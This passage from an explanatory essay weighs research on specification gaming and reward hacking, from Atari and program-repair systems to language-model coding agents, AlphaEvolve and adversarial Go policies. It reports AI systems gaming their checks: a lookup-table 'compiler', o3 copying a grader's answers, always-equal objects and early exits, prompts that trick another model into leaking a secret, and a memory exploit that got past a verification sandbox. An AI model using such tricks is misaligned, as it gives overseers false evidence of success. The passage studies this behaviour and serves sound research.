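Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that long defeated reinforcement learning agents, provides two more examples. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes Go-Explore, a method that returns to promising situations before exploring further. Its high scores exposed a bug in the software that runs the game: any score above a million was treated as a loss of a million points. No earlier algorithm had come close to triggering this bug. One version of Go-Explore also learnt to sacrifice lives to get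 past hazards or return to a room's entrance, because dying carried no penalty.

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) reports another, previously undocumented bug in the same game. If the agent jumps from a rope to a certain platform while carrying a key, the game takes the key and awards points. A tree search, which branches out from situations it has already reached, found the bug while exploring. The researchers had to write a check that ended any attempt to use it.

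The two Montezuma's Revenge papers suggest that improving the search is not enough to make flaws irrelevant, because a better search can also bring the agent to parts of the game that nobody has checked. This evidence is limited, since neither paper compared how many bugs weak and strong searchers find.

### Four ways to search for a software patch

Automatic program repair gives a closer comparison because researchers ran several search methods on the same faulty programs and tests. A repair system generates many small changes to a program, called patches, and accepts one if the program then passes its test suite. The objective is to pass the suite, and the intended goal is a working repair.

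In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined three such systems. GenProg uses a genetic algorithm that combines and mutates patches, RSRepair draws patches at random, and AE works through them systematically. Qi and colleagues called a patch plausible if it gave the right output for every input in the test suite, and correct if it removed the defect.

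They also built a fourth system, Kali, which can only remove functionality. It deletes a piece of code, makes a function return early, or forces a condition to be always true or always false. Kali tries these changes in a fixed order and stops at the first plausible patch.

| System | Search method | Defects attempted | Originally reported as fixed | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
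|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | Genetic algorithm | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | Random search | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | Systematic search | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | Fixed order, removal only | 105 | Not applicable | 27 | 3 |

The RSRepair row is hard to compare with the others because RSRepair's developers chose 24 defects from those GenProg had reportedly fixed. Qi and colleagues also note that 36 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes of functionality, not bugs.

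Many of the original successes came from faulty scoring. For the image-processing library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only whether the program reported that it had finished normally, not whether its output was correct. For the programming language PHP, the patched version ran the script that tested it, so a patch could affect its own score, and the system could count a crash as a pass.

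Most of the plausible patches, which passed every test fairly, were also wrong. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 only removed functionality, as did 37 of RSRepair's 44 and 22 of AE's 27. One set of patches removed a safety check from libtiff and reopened a security hole through which an attacker could run code. The patches for the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress ordinary files.

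The tests for all four systems had the same weakness. Often the only test that used the faulty feature was the one that failed, so removing the feature made that test pass without making any others fail. An exploit like this is a single change to the original program, so finding it takes very little search. Kali never had more than 1,700 patches to try for a defect and usually found a plausible one within tens of minutes.

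GenProg's genetic algorithm did little better than random search because its score provided almost no guidance. The score counted the number of tests passed, and in most cases the original program already passed all but one, leaving no intermediate progress to reward. Rival researchers reported that RSRepair, which uses random search, found patches faster and with fewer trials.

In an experiment by Qi and colleagues, better tests did not push GenProg's search towards real repairs, as a supporter of premise 4a would expect them to. The researchers corrected the scoring, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. When they added tests that exposed those as well, it produced none.

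Part of the problem was probably that GenProg could not express the right answer, however long it searched. It can only copy or remove existing statements, and a study of human changes to six programs found that only 3 to 17 percent could be put together from existing code. A later system, SPR, could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but only three of those patches were available to GenProg.

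Long and Rinard examined the patches available to the program repair system SPR and its successor Prophet, as Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*. Wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. When a system accepted an early patch that passed, giving it more patches to search led to fewer correct repairs.

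Prophet did better by using information that the tests did not contain. It learnt from a large collection of human repairs which kinds of change tend to be correct, and tried those first. It repaired 14 of the 105 defects correctly, compared with GenProg's two. This gives some support to the idea behind premise 4b, that knowledge of what people want can lead to better solutions. But Prophet's designers had built that knowledge into the order of the search, so Prophet was not a general reasoner choosing to ignore an exploit.

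Qi and colleagues argue that human programmers can work with weak tests because they understand the program more broadly and are motivated to repair it. Both the understanding and the motivation matter for 4b. Understanding alone is not always enough. Wu and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment, novice programmers also wrote patches that passed the tests they were given but failed others.

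### Whether the weakness remains in newer repair systems

Later repair systems use language models, and far fewer of their passing patches are incorrect. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an analysis of three systems on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, in which 7.8 percent of passing patches were incorrect. For GenProg, 16 of the 18 defects with a plausible patch had no correct one. The programs and tests differ too much to attribute the whole improvement to better optimizers.

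The 7.8 percent may also be too low. It counts only the 68 patches, out of 877, that failed when the researchers ran the developers' other tests. Wu and colleagues report that 260 of the patches behaved differently from the developers' own repairs in automatically generated tests. Of the 77 that people inspected, 22 were wrong, four were correct and 51 were unclear. A wrong patch is not necessarily an exploit, since the system may simply have made a mistake that the tests missed.

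One newer experiment changed the amount of optimization while using the same language models. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) let two models revise their patches in response to visible tests, then checked the results against hidden ones. The following counts, which come from Wu and colleagues, cover patches that passed the visible tests:

| Model | Stage | Passed hidden tests | Failed hidden tests |
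|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Before revision | 179 | 50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After revision | 187 | 64 |
| GPT-4o | Before revision | 118 | 58 |
| GPT-4o | After revision | 127 | 71 |

For the first model, revising against the visible objective therefore added eight good patches and 14 that only looked right. For the second, it added nine good patches and 13 that only looked right. Both models had far more software knowledge than GenProg.

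### More optimization on flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made the most direct classical test of what happens as optimization increases. They used four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting restrictions during a COVID outbreak, playing the Atari game Riverraid, and giving insulin to a patient with diabetes. For each task, they defined a true reward and one or more flawed versions of it, called proxies. They then trained agents on a proxy and measured the true reward.

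Their main method was to change the size of the agents' neural networks, with the largest having between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies:

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
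| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Measures health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

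The clearest case involves cars joining a highway, some of them controlled by the agent. The designers wanted short journeys, and the proxy rewarded a high average speed, which sounds almost equivalent. Smaller networks learnt to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones learnt to stop their cars on the slip road and never merge, which let the highway traffic go faster but left the people in the stopped cars stuck.

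A little arithmetic shows why this pays. Suppose $N$ cars are on the highway and one car is waiting to join. If it merges, all of them travel at speed $v$. If it stops, the others each go faster by an amount $d$. The average speed rises from $v$ to

$$\frac{N(v+d)}{N+1}$$

whenever $Nd>v$. With 20 cars travelling at 20 metres per second, they each have to gain just over one metre per second. The stopped car's journey, meanwhile, never ends.

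Pan and colleagues call a change like this a phase transition. With four of the proxies, as the networks grew, the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively at some size and the true reward dropped sharply. A designer who had tested only small networks would have seen a sensible merging policy and had little warning of the change. In the traffic task that used average speed as the proxy, their example of an acceptable network had only four units in its hidden layer.

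Gaming also didn't require a badly chosen proxy. In most tasks, the proxy and the true reward rose and fell together across the situations the agents met, even where the agents ended up gaming the proxy. They moved in opposite directions only in the highway task with average speed as the proxy.

The count of five depends partly on what the researchers called the true reward. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar more than smaller ones did. The larger networks count as worse only because the true reward measured the cost of treatment, and the extra insulin cost more than it saved in hospital visits. In the COVID task, the larger network introduced restrictions early and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but the true reward included a political penalty for acting before the danger was visible. A doctor might prefer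 the larger network in both cases. The highway result is more convincing because permanently stranding some cars conflicts with the goal of shortening journeys.

### Which notion of strength the study varied

Pan and colleagues write of more "capable" agents, but they did not vary general capability. They define optimization power as the range of policies that an agent can effectively search, and changed it in four ways:

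- **Network size** determines how complicated a policy the agent can represent.
- **Training steps** are the closest match to search pressure. In Riverraid, the proxy and the true reward at first rose together, but with further training the true reward fell.
- **Action detail** determines how finely an agent can control its cars. With finer control, the proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell.
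- **Observation detail** came from testing more of the simulated population for COVID. Again the proxy reward hardly changed, and the true reward fell slightly.

The last two are not clear cases of greater search power. The agents scored no higher on the proxy, so they were no stronger by that measure, yet their policies became worse by the designers' standard. The Riverraid result shows that different kinds of strength can also have different effects. The proxy that underweighted smooth movement did no harm as the networks grew, but it did cause harm as training continued.

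None of the four changes made an agent understand what traffic rules or public health policies are for. Even the largest network had learnt only one task, by trial and error. The study is therefore strong evidence against 4a in cases like the highway merge, where stronger optimization moved the agent from the intended solution to an exploit, but it doesn't test 4b, which concerns agents that understand what the designers want.

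It also doesn't show that more optimization always leads to gaming. Four of the proxies did no harm as the networks grew. In Riverraid, where the proxy penalized shooting, larger networks flew more skilfully, survived longer and scored more points in the ordinary game. Some agents still exploited this proxy through a bug that held the plane still at the start of a level while the simulator kept running, which earned them a high reward for surviving without firing.

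Pan and colleagues expected gaming to become more common as AI developers used larger models and more computation. Later work complicates that forecast. Larger language models usually have more knowledge as well as greater search ability, and *SpecBench* (2026) found smaller gaps between visible and hidden test results in generally more capable models.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) suggests that the availability of legitimate reward affects whether models hack. During training, two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, solved tasks properly for a time and then returned to reward hacking. When the researchers replaced the hardest tasks with easy ones, Phi-4-mini kept solving tasks properly, but Llama, which found fewer correct solutions, still went back to hacking. The researchers then limited how many correct answers could count towards each training update. The lower the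 limit, the sooner both models returned to hacking, although neither had become larger or more knowledgeable.

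## Experiments with language models that separate capability from search

Language models let researchers vary general capability and search pressure separately. They can raise search pressure alone by drawing more answers from one model and keeping the best, or raise capability alone by switching to a more knowledgeable model and selecting from the same number of answers. Researchers could not raise general capability this way in classical experiments, because even the largest networks that Pan and colleagues used were each trained on only one task.

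### More draws from the same model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), from OpenAI, reported the first careful measurements of optimization against reward models. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the intended goal. They used its judgements of 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, which served as the flawed objective.

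They then optimized against the smaller models in two ways, with best-of-$n$ and with reinforcement learning. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original one. The gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method. A larger $\alpha$ means early optimization helps more, and a larger $\beta$ means the benefit runs out sooner.

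The best-of-$n$ curve is an upside-down parabola in $d$. It peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. If the peak came at 4 nats, or about 150 draws, the selected answers would be no better than unselected ones at 16 nats, or about 24 million draws. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 draws, then tested it successfully with up to 60,000.

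Gao and colleagues think the main cause of the fall is that selection pushes answers outside the range of the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better in that data, so the model keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random noise in the objective would not explain the fall. If the score were the true value plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same spread, half of any apparent gain would be real on average, so more selection would still help.

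These curves are strong evidence that search pressure alone can turn a useful objective into a harmful one, because the model that wrote the answers was not trained further between the best of 10 and the best of 10,000. The flaws in the objective also mattered, since the peak was higher with reward models that were larger or had more training data.

### A larger model under the same selection

Gao and colleagues also compared two answer-writing models, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both, although the researchers had expected the larger model to exploit the reward model sooner. The reward model also overrated both models' answers by nearly the same amount. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from optimization.

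With best-of-$n$, the divergence formula depends only on the number of draws, so both models peaked after roughly the same amount of selection. The larger model's greater capability did not protect it or make it better at exploitation.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this is a narrow test. They tried only two model sizes, and neither model could manipulate the reward model strategically. They warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

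A follow-up with newer models suggests that the amount of information in the objective limits how much selection can help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The improvement in gold score grew roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence allowed, in nats. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, further optimization brings no further real improvement and risks making answers worse. If 20,000 comparisons all bear on a question, the theory puts the useful limit somewhere between 5 and 10 nats. Doubling the data raises it by at most 0.7.

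Aouad and colleagues proved that their upper limit holds no matter how an optimizer uses the comparisons, but the proof assumes that the optimizer has no other information about what people want. A model that had learnt human preferences elsewhere could do better if it acted on that knowledge instead of the score. Premise 4b depends on the same condition.

### Visible and held-out tests

Programming tasks allow a more direct comparison of models, because a program can pass the tests the model sees and fail others. *SpecBench* contains 30 such tasks, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each agent receives a written specification and visible tests, which mostly check one feature at a time. Held-out tests then check the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows in separate queries,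 while a held-out test does both in one query.

For a program $c$, the gap is the difference between its two pass rates:

$$\Delta(c)=s_{\text{visible}}(c)-s_{\text{held-out}}(c).$$

A reference program passes every test in both sets, so each task has a solution with no gap.

Across about 2,000 runs, nearly all the models did almost equally well on the visible tests but differed on the held-out ones. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, tended to have smaller gaps between visible and held-out scores, although even the strongest had one. Gaps were also larger on longer tasks. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

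A gap can appear when an agent tries to write a proper program and isn't good enough, as well as when it games its tests. So although more capable models seem to game their tests less, this may not support the sceptic's view.

Suppose an honest programmer gets each feature right 95% of the time, and each held-out test needs five features to work together. If mistakes are independent, the programmer passes 95% of the visible tests and $0.95^5$, or about 77%, of the held-out ones. The gap is 18 points, even though the programmer made no attempt to exploit the tests. A better programmer, who gets each feature right 99% of the time, has a gap of only 4 points.

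The failures the researchers inspected suggest that this explains much of the trend. In one database, each feature worked separately, but the parts could not share information. The database passed all the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones. The researchers do not consider this deliberate. Such failures were much more common than deliberate exploits, and weaker models produced more of them.

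Such a database still fits a purely behavioural definition of specification gaming, since it scores highly without doing its job. The robot that learnt to slide had no intentions either. The cause still matters, because better programming skill should shrink a gap caused by inability but may help an agent find a deliberate exploit.

A gap can also come from an omission in the tests. Under human supervision, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, which translates source code into a program that a computer can run. Its developers had tested the compiler on more than 900 valid programs, and it passed every test. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. It handled valid programs well but accepted invalid ones that it should have rejected, which the developers' tests had not covered.

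A compiler that doesn't work at all also has a gap of zero, because it fails both sets of tests. A small gap therefore doesn't show that a program solves the task as intended.

Adding combined-feature tests to the visible set narrowed the gap only sometimes. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agents could do the work once the visible tests required it. But on the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points as agents struggled to satisfy more tests at once. The smaller gaps of capable models are therefore good evidence that these models write better programs, but weak evidence that they pass up exploits they could use.

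### A genuine compiler and a lookup table

The SpecBench researchers also varied the search procedure around each agent. They compared three:

- **AIDE** keeps a tree of programs and usually expands the one with the highest visible score.
- **Linear** revises a single program repeatedly and returns the last version.
- **Autoresearch** also revises one program but returns the version with the highest visible score.

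No search procedure was consistently safest. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had gaps of about 43 to 48 points with all three procedures. OpenAI's Codex had its largest gap with Autoresearch and its best held-out score with AIDE. OpenCode, an open-source agent running models from several other companies, had its largest gap with AIDE. Overall, the model mattered more than the search procedure.

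The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and for Codex and Claude Code it rose in the later steps. The largest gaps often grew as well. This suggests that the gaps did not come only from stopping too early, since more steps should then have closed them.

For example, in one run on the C compiler task, Codex first wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later it ran the visible test programs through a compiler already installed on the computer and stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table. Its new "compiler" recognised each test program and printed the stored answer. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and AIDE chose it over the genuine compiler because its visible score was higher.

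The trick came from the language model's knowledge, and selection made it the final answer. A perfect compiler would have scored 100%, so a much better search might have found one that beat the lookup table. But adding the missing answers to the table would also have raised its score to 100%, with far less work. Premise 4a requires the intended solution to score higher than any exploit, and a perfect compiler could only tie with a complete table.

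In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, the same team had measured the effect of extra steps. They gave three language models 43 tasks that involved speeding up small programs for graphics chips. Each model could see how fast its program ran in isolation. The researchers also measured whether the program sped up the training of a full AI system, which was the real purpose. The gap between the share of tasks with a speedup in isolation and the share with a speedup in full training grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

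Because the models stayed the same, the comparison is good evidence that more search widens the difference, but it does not show that the models grew more inclined to cheat. Part of the rise could come from more tasks showing any visible improvement. A program can also run faster in isolation without any trick and still have no effect on the larger system.

The researchers then asked the models to review their own work for reward hacking whenever the visible score improved. On the graphics-chip tasks, this reduced the share of all runs that improved the visible score without any real improvement from 78.5% to 59.1%. On ten algorithm-design tasks, that share rose from 44.1% to 64.8% after the same kind of review. Prompting a model to think about the intended goal therefore did not reliably make it pursue that goal.

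### Two models with the same origins

Researchers can separate exploits from honest mistakes by looking at what an agent does instead of comparing test scores. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) recorded every command and file that 13 models used while they processed data, searched logs, sped up code and reconstructed damaged files. A program then looked for actions such as reading the grader's files, changing the scoring code or inventing results for a skipped step. An honest attempt that failed did not count as an exploit. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found three false alarms, and a check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits.

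In one task, an agent had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps to do honestly. OpenAI's o3 noticed a file containing the grader's precomputed answers and copied them in two steps.

The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and the same initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers, but moved R1-Zero straight to reinforcement learning. V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. The difference was similar in all four groups of tasks.

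This points towards training pressure, because reinforcement learning repeatedly strengthens whatever behavior earned reward. The two models also completed similar shares of the tasks, 77.8% and 81.2%, so a large difference in ability is an unlikely explanation.

But the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. V3 was also trained on examples of good answers, which R1-Zero was not, and these may have taught V3 to behave well. Reinforcement learning might also have improved reasoning skills that help a model spot exploits. Thaman therefore calls the comparison observational. Isolating the effect would require training copies of one model that differ only in how much reinforcement learning they receive.

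Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show the same pattern, with higher exploit rates in those that relied more on reinforcement learning for reasoning. These comparisons are less controlled because the models differ in many other ways. The table gives results for eight of the 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Tasks completed | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder versions |
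|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of tasks, but on the standard versions Claude Opus 4.5 never used an exploit, while o3 used one in nearly one case in eight. At this level of ability, capability does not determine whether a model exploits its tests. The Claude results give premise 4b some support, because a capable model left available exploits alone. However, the Claude models' developers trained them to behave well, so the results don't show that understanding alone was enough to prevent exploitation.

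### When honest work gets harder

The last column of the table comes from versions of the tasks with more data, tighter limits and misleading files. The same exploits were available, but a successful honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. All 13 models used exploits more often. The increases for the two newest Claude models are too small to be statistically reliable on their own, but the pattern across all the models is very unlikely to be chance.

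Thaman suggests that models turn to exploits when cheating becomes much simpler than doing the task honestly. This would help explain why capability can appear to reduce gaming. A stronger model can do more tasks easily, so it has less to gain from a shortcut. If its users then give it harder tasks, the reduction in gaming may disappear.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found a more extreme version of this effect in *EvilGenie*. Some of their programming problems were ambiguous. For example, a problem might have several valid answers while the tests accepted only one, chosen arbitrarily. An honest program was very unlikely to pass, and models hacked these problems much more often. Such cases are weak evidence of how a model behaves when an honest solution is feasible, so a benchmark that mixes the two kinds can make a model look more inclined to cheat than it usually is.

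In Thaman's experiment, stricter checks and restricted access to files cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. The models were just as capable as before, and task completion barely changed (83.2% against 82.8%). The drop supports premise 1, that exploits depend on flaws in the environment. Because Thaman had modelled the original setup on common practice and had not planted any weaknesses, the result also shows that current developers often leave such flaws in place.

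### Learning to predict the evaluator

So far, capability has looked less important than search pressure and opportunity. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) provides the best evidence that capability plays a larger role. The researchers trained language models by reinforcement learning on programming problems, using incomplete tests with three known weaknesses. A program could return an object that compares as equal to any expected answer, exit early, or interfere with a settings file that the testing software loads. The models were not told about these weaknesses. The researchers used a complete set of tests, which did not affect training, to check whether the programs worked.

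At regular points in training, the researchers asked the model about a fixed collection of programs. Their questions tested three abilities, which crossed a set threshold in this order in a 14-billion-parameter model:

1. At about step 27, it could judge whether a program solved the problem.
2. At about step 47, it could predict whether the incomplete tests would accept the program.
3. At about step 103, it could explain how a program might pass those tests without solving the problem.

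Exploitation became frequent only at about step 164. By the end, the model's programs passed 86% of the incomplete tests on average but 12% of the complete ones.

The order suggests that understanding the evaluator helps a model exploit it, but isolated exploits came earlier. At step 40, for example, the model returned an object that claimed to equal everything, and apparently mistook this for a correct solution. By step 140, it acknowledged that the trick did not solve the problem but submitted it because the tests would accept it. A model can therefore first produce an exploit without understanding that it is one, much as a classical search does, and later use it knowingly and often.

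Timing alone can't show that the understanding caused the exploits, since both could result from longer training. Beigi and colleagues therefore identified patterns in the model's internal activity that corresponded to the three abilities and removed them. The exploit rate fell by 26 percentage points, while performance on programming questions without an evaluator hardly changed (61% before, 59% after). Honest but imperfect solutions also became rarer and ordinary failures rose, so removing the patterns did not simply turn exploits into good programs. The experiment is still much stronger evidence than the timing that the understanding caused the exploits.

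The researchers also trained models of different sizes in the same environment for the same amount of time:

| Parameters | Known exploits for which the model showed all three abilities | Exploit rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 10% | 8% |
| 7 billion | 62% | 48% |
| 14 billion | 78% | 65% |

Here, unlike in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger models exploited the objective much more, perhaps because the exploit is harder to produce. A reward model's mistakes can involve ordinary features of an answer, such as its length, which a small model can easily produce. An object that compares as equal to everything requires specific code that a small model may almost never write. If so, greater capability makes the exploit more common among the candidates, and selection then favors it. However, the smallest model's result is hard to interpret on its own, because a model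 that struggles to write working programs will also struggle to write working exploits.

The researchers took a model that was exploiting the flawed tests in about 40% of cases and began rewarding it according to the complete tests. The exploitation rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, while the model's ability to explain the exploits stayed almost the same. When the researchers restored the flawed tests, the model returned to frequent exploitation in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

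This result weighs against premise 4b, because the model could tell a working program from a fake one throughout, yet its behavior depended on which one earned the reward. It also weighs against the view that capability is irrelevant, since the model's retained knowledge is probably why the second round of exploitation was so much faster. The experiments cover only programming and a few known weaknesses, so exploits that nobody has planned for may develop differently.

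### Language models inside an evolutionary loop

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, is the best documented system that puts a language model inside an evolutionary loop. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that the language model replaces random mutation. It receives some of the best programs found so far and writes modified versions, which a scoring program grades.

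In most of the mathematical experiments, each program was itself a search method with a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best object it could. One slow request to the language model could therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates.

The combination has considerable search power. The team tried it on 67 mathematical problems, and Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of these results in a few months, whereas his team, who were not experts in many of the fields, needed a day or two. Systems that also find proofs have since overtaken AlphaEvolve in mathematics, but it remains useful for comparing search with knowledge.

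Georgiev and colleagues ran the same search loop with a cheap language model and an expensive one. On one fairly simple problem, more search could make up for the cheap model's lower capability. It needed about twice as many requests to reach a good result, but it still cost less overall because the expensive model cost 15 to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. On a harder problem, more search could not make up the difference, and the cheap model never found the most elaborate solutions.

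The researchers did not count how many exploits each model found, so the experiment cannot show whether capability made gaming more likely. But they report a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploited flaws in the scoring. For example, the scoring program might check only at selected points that a function was positive, so the function could be negative between them.

Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians on the team, described another case in a post reproduced in neonvagabond.xyz's *math discovery at scale*. The team wanted a polygon in which every corner had four other corners at exactly the same distance, but their scoring program accepted approximately equal distances. Corners placed very close together can pass such a check because they are all nearly the same distance from any point far away. Tao wrote that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good at locating" exploits of this kind.

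In another experiment, AlphaEvolve had to write programs that identified a hidden mathematical function. The programs could, at a penalty, ask simple questions of a second language model that had been given the function and told not to reveal it. At first they asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later programs used wording that tricked the second model into repeating the formula, and the best ones differed in how quickly they did this. The team then limited the replies to yes or no.

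This exploit required general knowledge, because a program had to ask, in ordinary language, a question that another model would mishandle. But like a sliding robot, it spread through the population because it scored better than the alternatives.

In a tiling problem, the instructions and the objective differed even more clearly. The team asked AlphaEvolve for a method that worked on square grids of every size, but scored it only on grids whose side length was a perfect square, such as 16 or 25. It found programs that were optimal for all of those sizes, but the one that the team tested on other sizes was unreliable on them. The language model's instructions included the general goal, but the selection process did not favour programs that achieved it.

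The Japanese company Sakana AI had a more public failure with its AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write faster programs for graphics chips. Sakana announced that some ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard versions. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 401* that an outside user found that some of the programs had avoided the correctness check. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's later statement confirming that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code. Sakana added that combining evolutionary optimization with language models "can also find ways to trick the verification sandbox".

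Exploits in this field are often simpler than that. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a benchmark for graphics-chip programs, lists common ways language models game the task. One is to call a ready-made operation instead of writing the low-level program. A model has to know that the operation exists, but it can then use this exploit in a single attempt, without evolutionary search.

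## Field comparisons of narrow searchers and general reasoners

Narrow searchers and general reasoners have searched for flaws in some of the same real targets, including a web browser and widely used software libraries. The board game Go provides a related case. People wanted these flaws found, so an optimizer that found one wasn't gaming its objective. The comparisons test how well each kind of optimizer can find flaws, but they don't test premise 4b, because nobody asked the optimizers to leave the flaws alone.

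### A novice-level program that beats KataGo

In 2022, KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program. It had learnt by playing against itself, and it looks ahead before each move. The number of positions it examines, called visits, measures how hard it searches. With 4,096 visits per move, it was already much stronger than the best human players.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its move in any position but could not see the network's weights. It started from random play, which loses almost every game against KataGo, so wins alone would have given it very little to learn from. The researchers therefore trained it first against an early version of KataGo, then against later versions, and then against the strongest version with increasing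 numbers of search visits, moving it to the next opponent whenever it won often enough.

Their first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo did not look ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then changed KataGo's rules for passing, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

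Repeating the training against the patched program produced a new adversary that exploits a different flaw. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo, but that would still have taken about six years on one graphics chip.

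The adversary plays badly against ordinary opponents. A novice on the research team beat it. It also played more than 2,300 games against the public on a Go server and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Its look-ahead modeled these opponents as KataGo, which may have hurt its play, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human players would have helped much.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary, so no single scale of Go strength can describe all three results. Like the CoastRunners agent, the adversary looks very strong when ranked by search power on its own objective, which was beating KataGo, and very weak when ranked by skill at Go.

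A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then used the ring trick without a computer's help to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. He also applied the trick, which narrow search had found, to a new opponent much more successfully than the adversary did. He beat Leela Zero, another superhuman program, while the adversary won only 6.1% of its games against it.

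Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these flaws before. But most of those players were practising or analysing games, so this is not a fair comparison of human insight and automated search.

The KataGo case is the clearest evidence that a narrow searcher can beat a far stronger player. But KataGo is narrow too, and unlike a person, it can't work out from a few losses that its opponents have found a trick.

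### Defended versions of KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring trick was under way. By May 2023, a defended version with 32 visits beat the original adversary in all 50 test games. After further training, the adversary started winning again.

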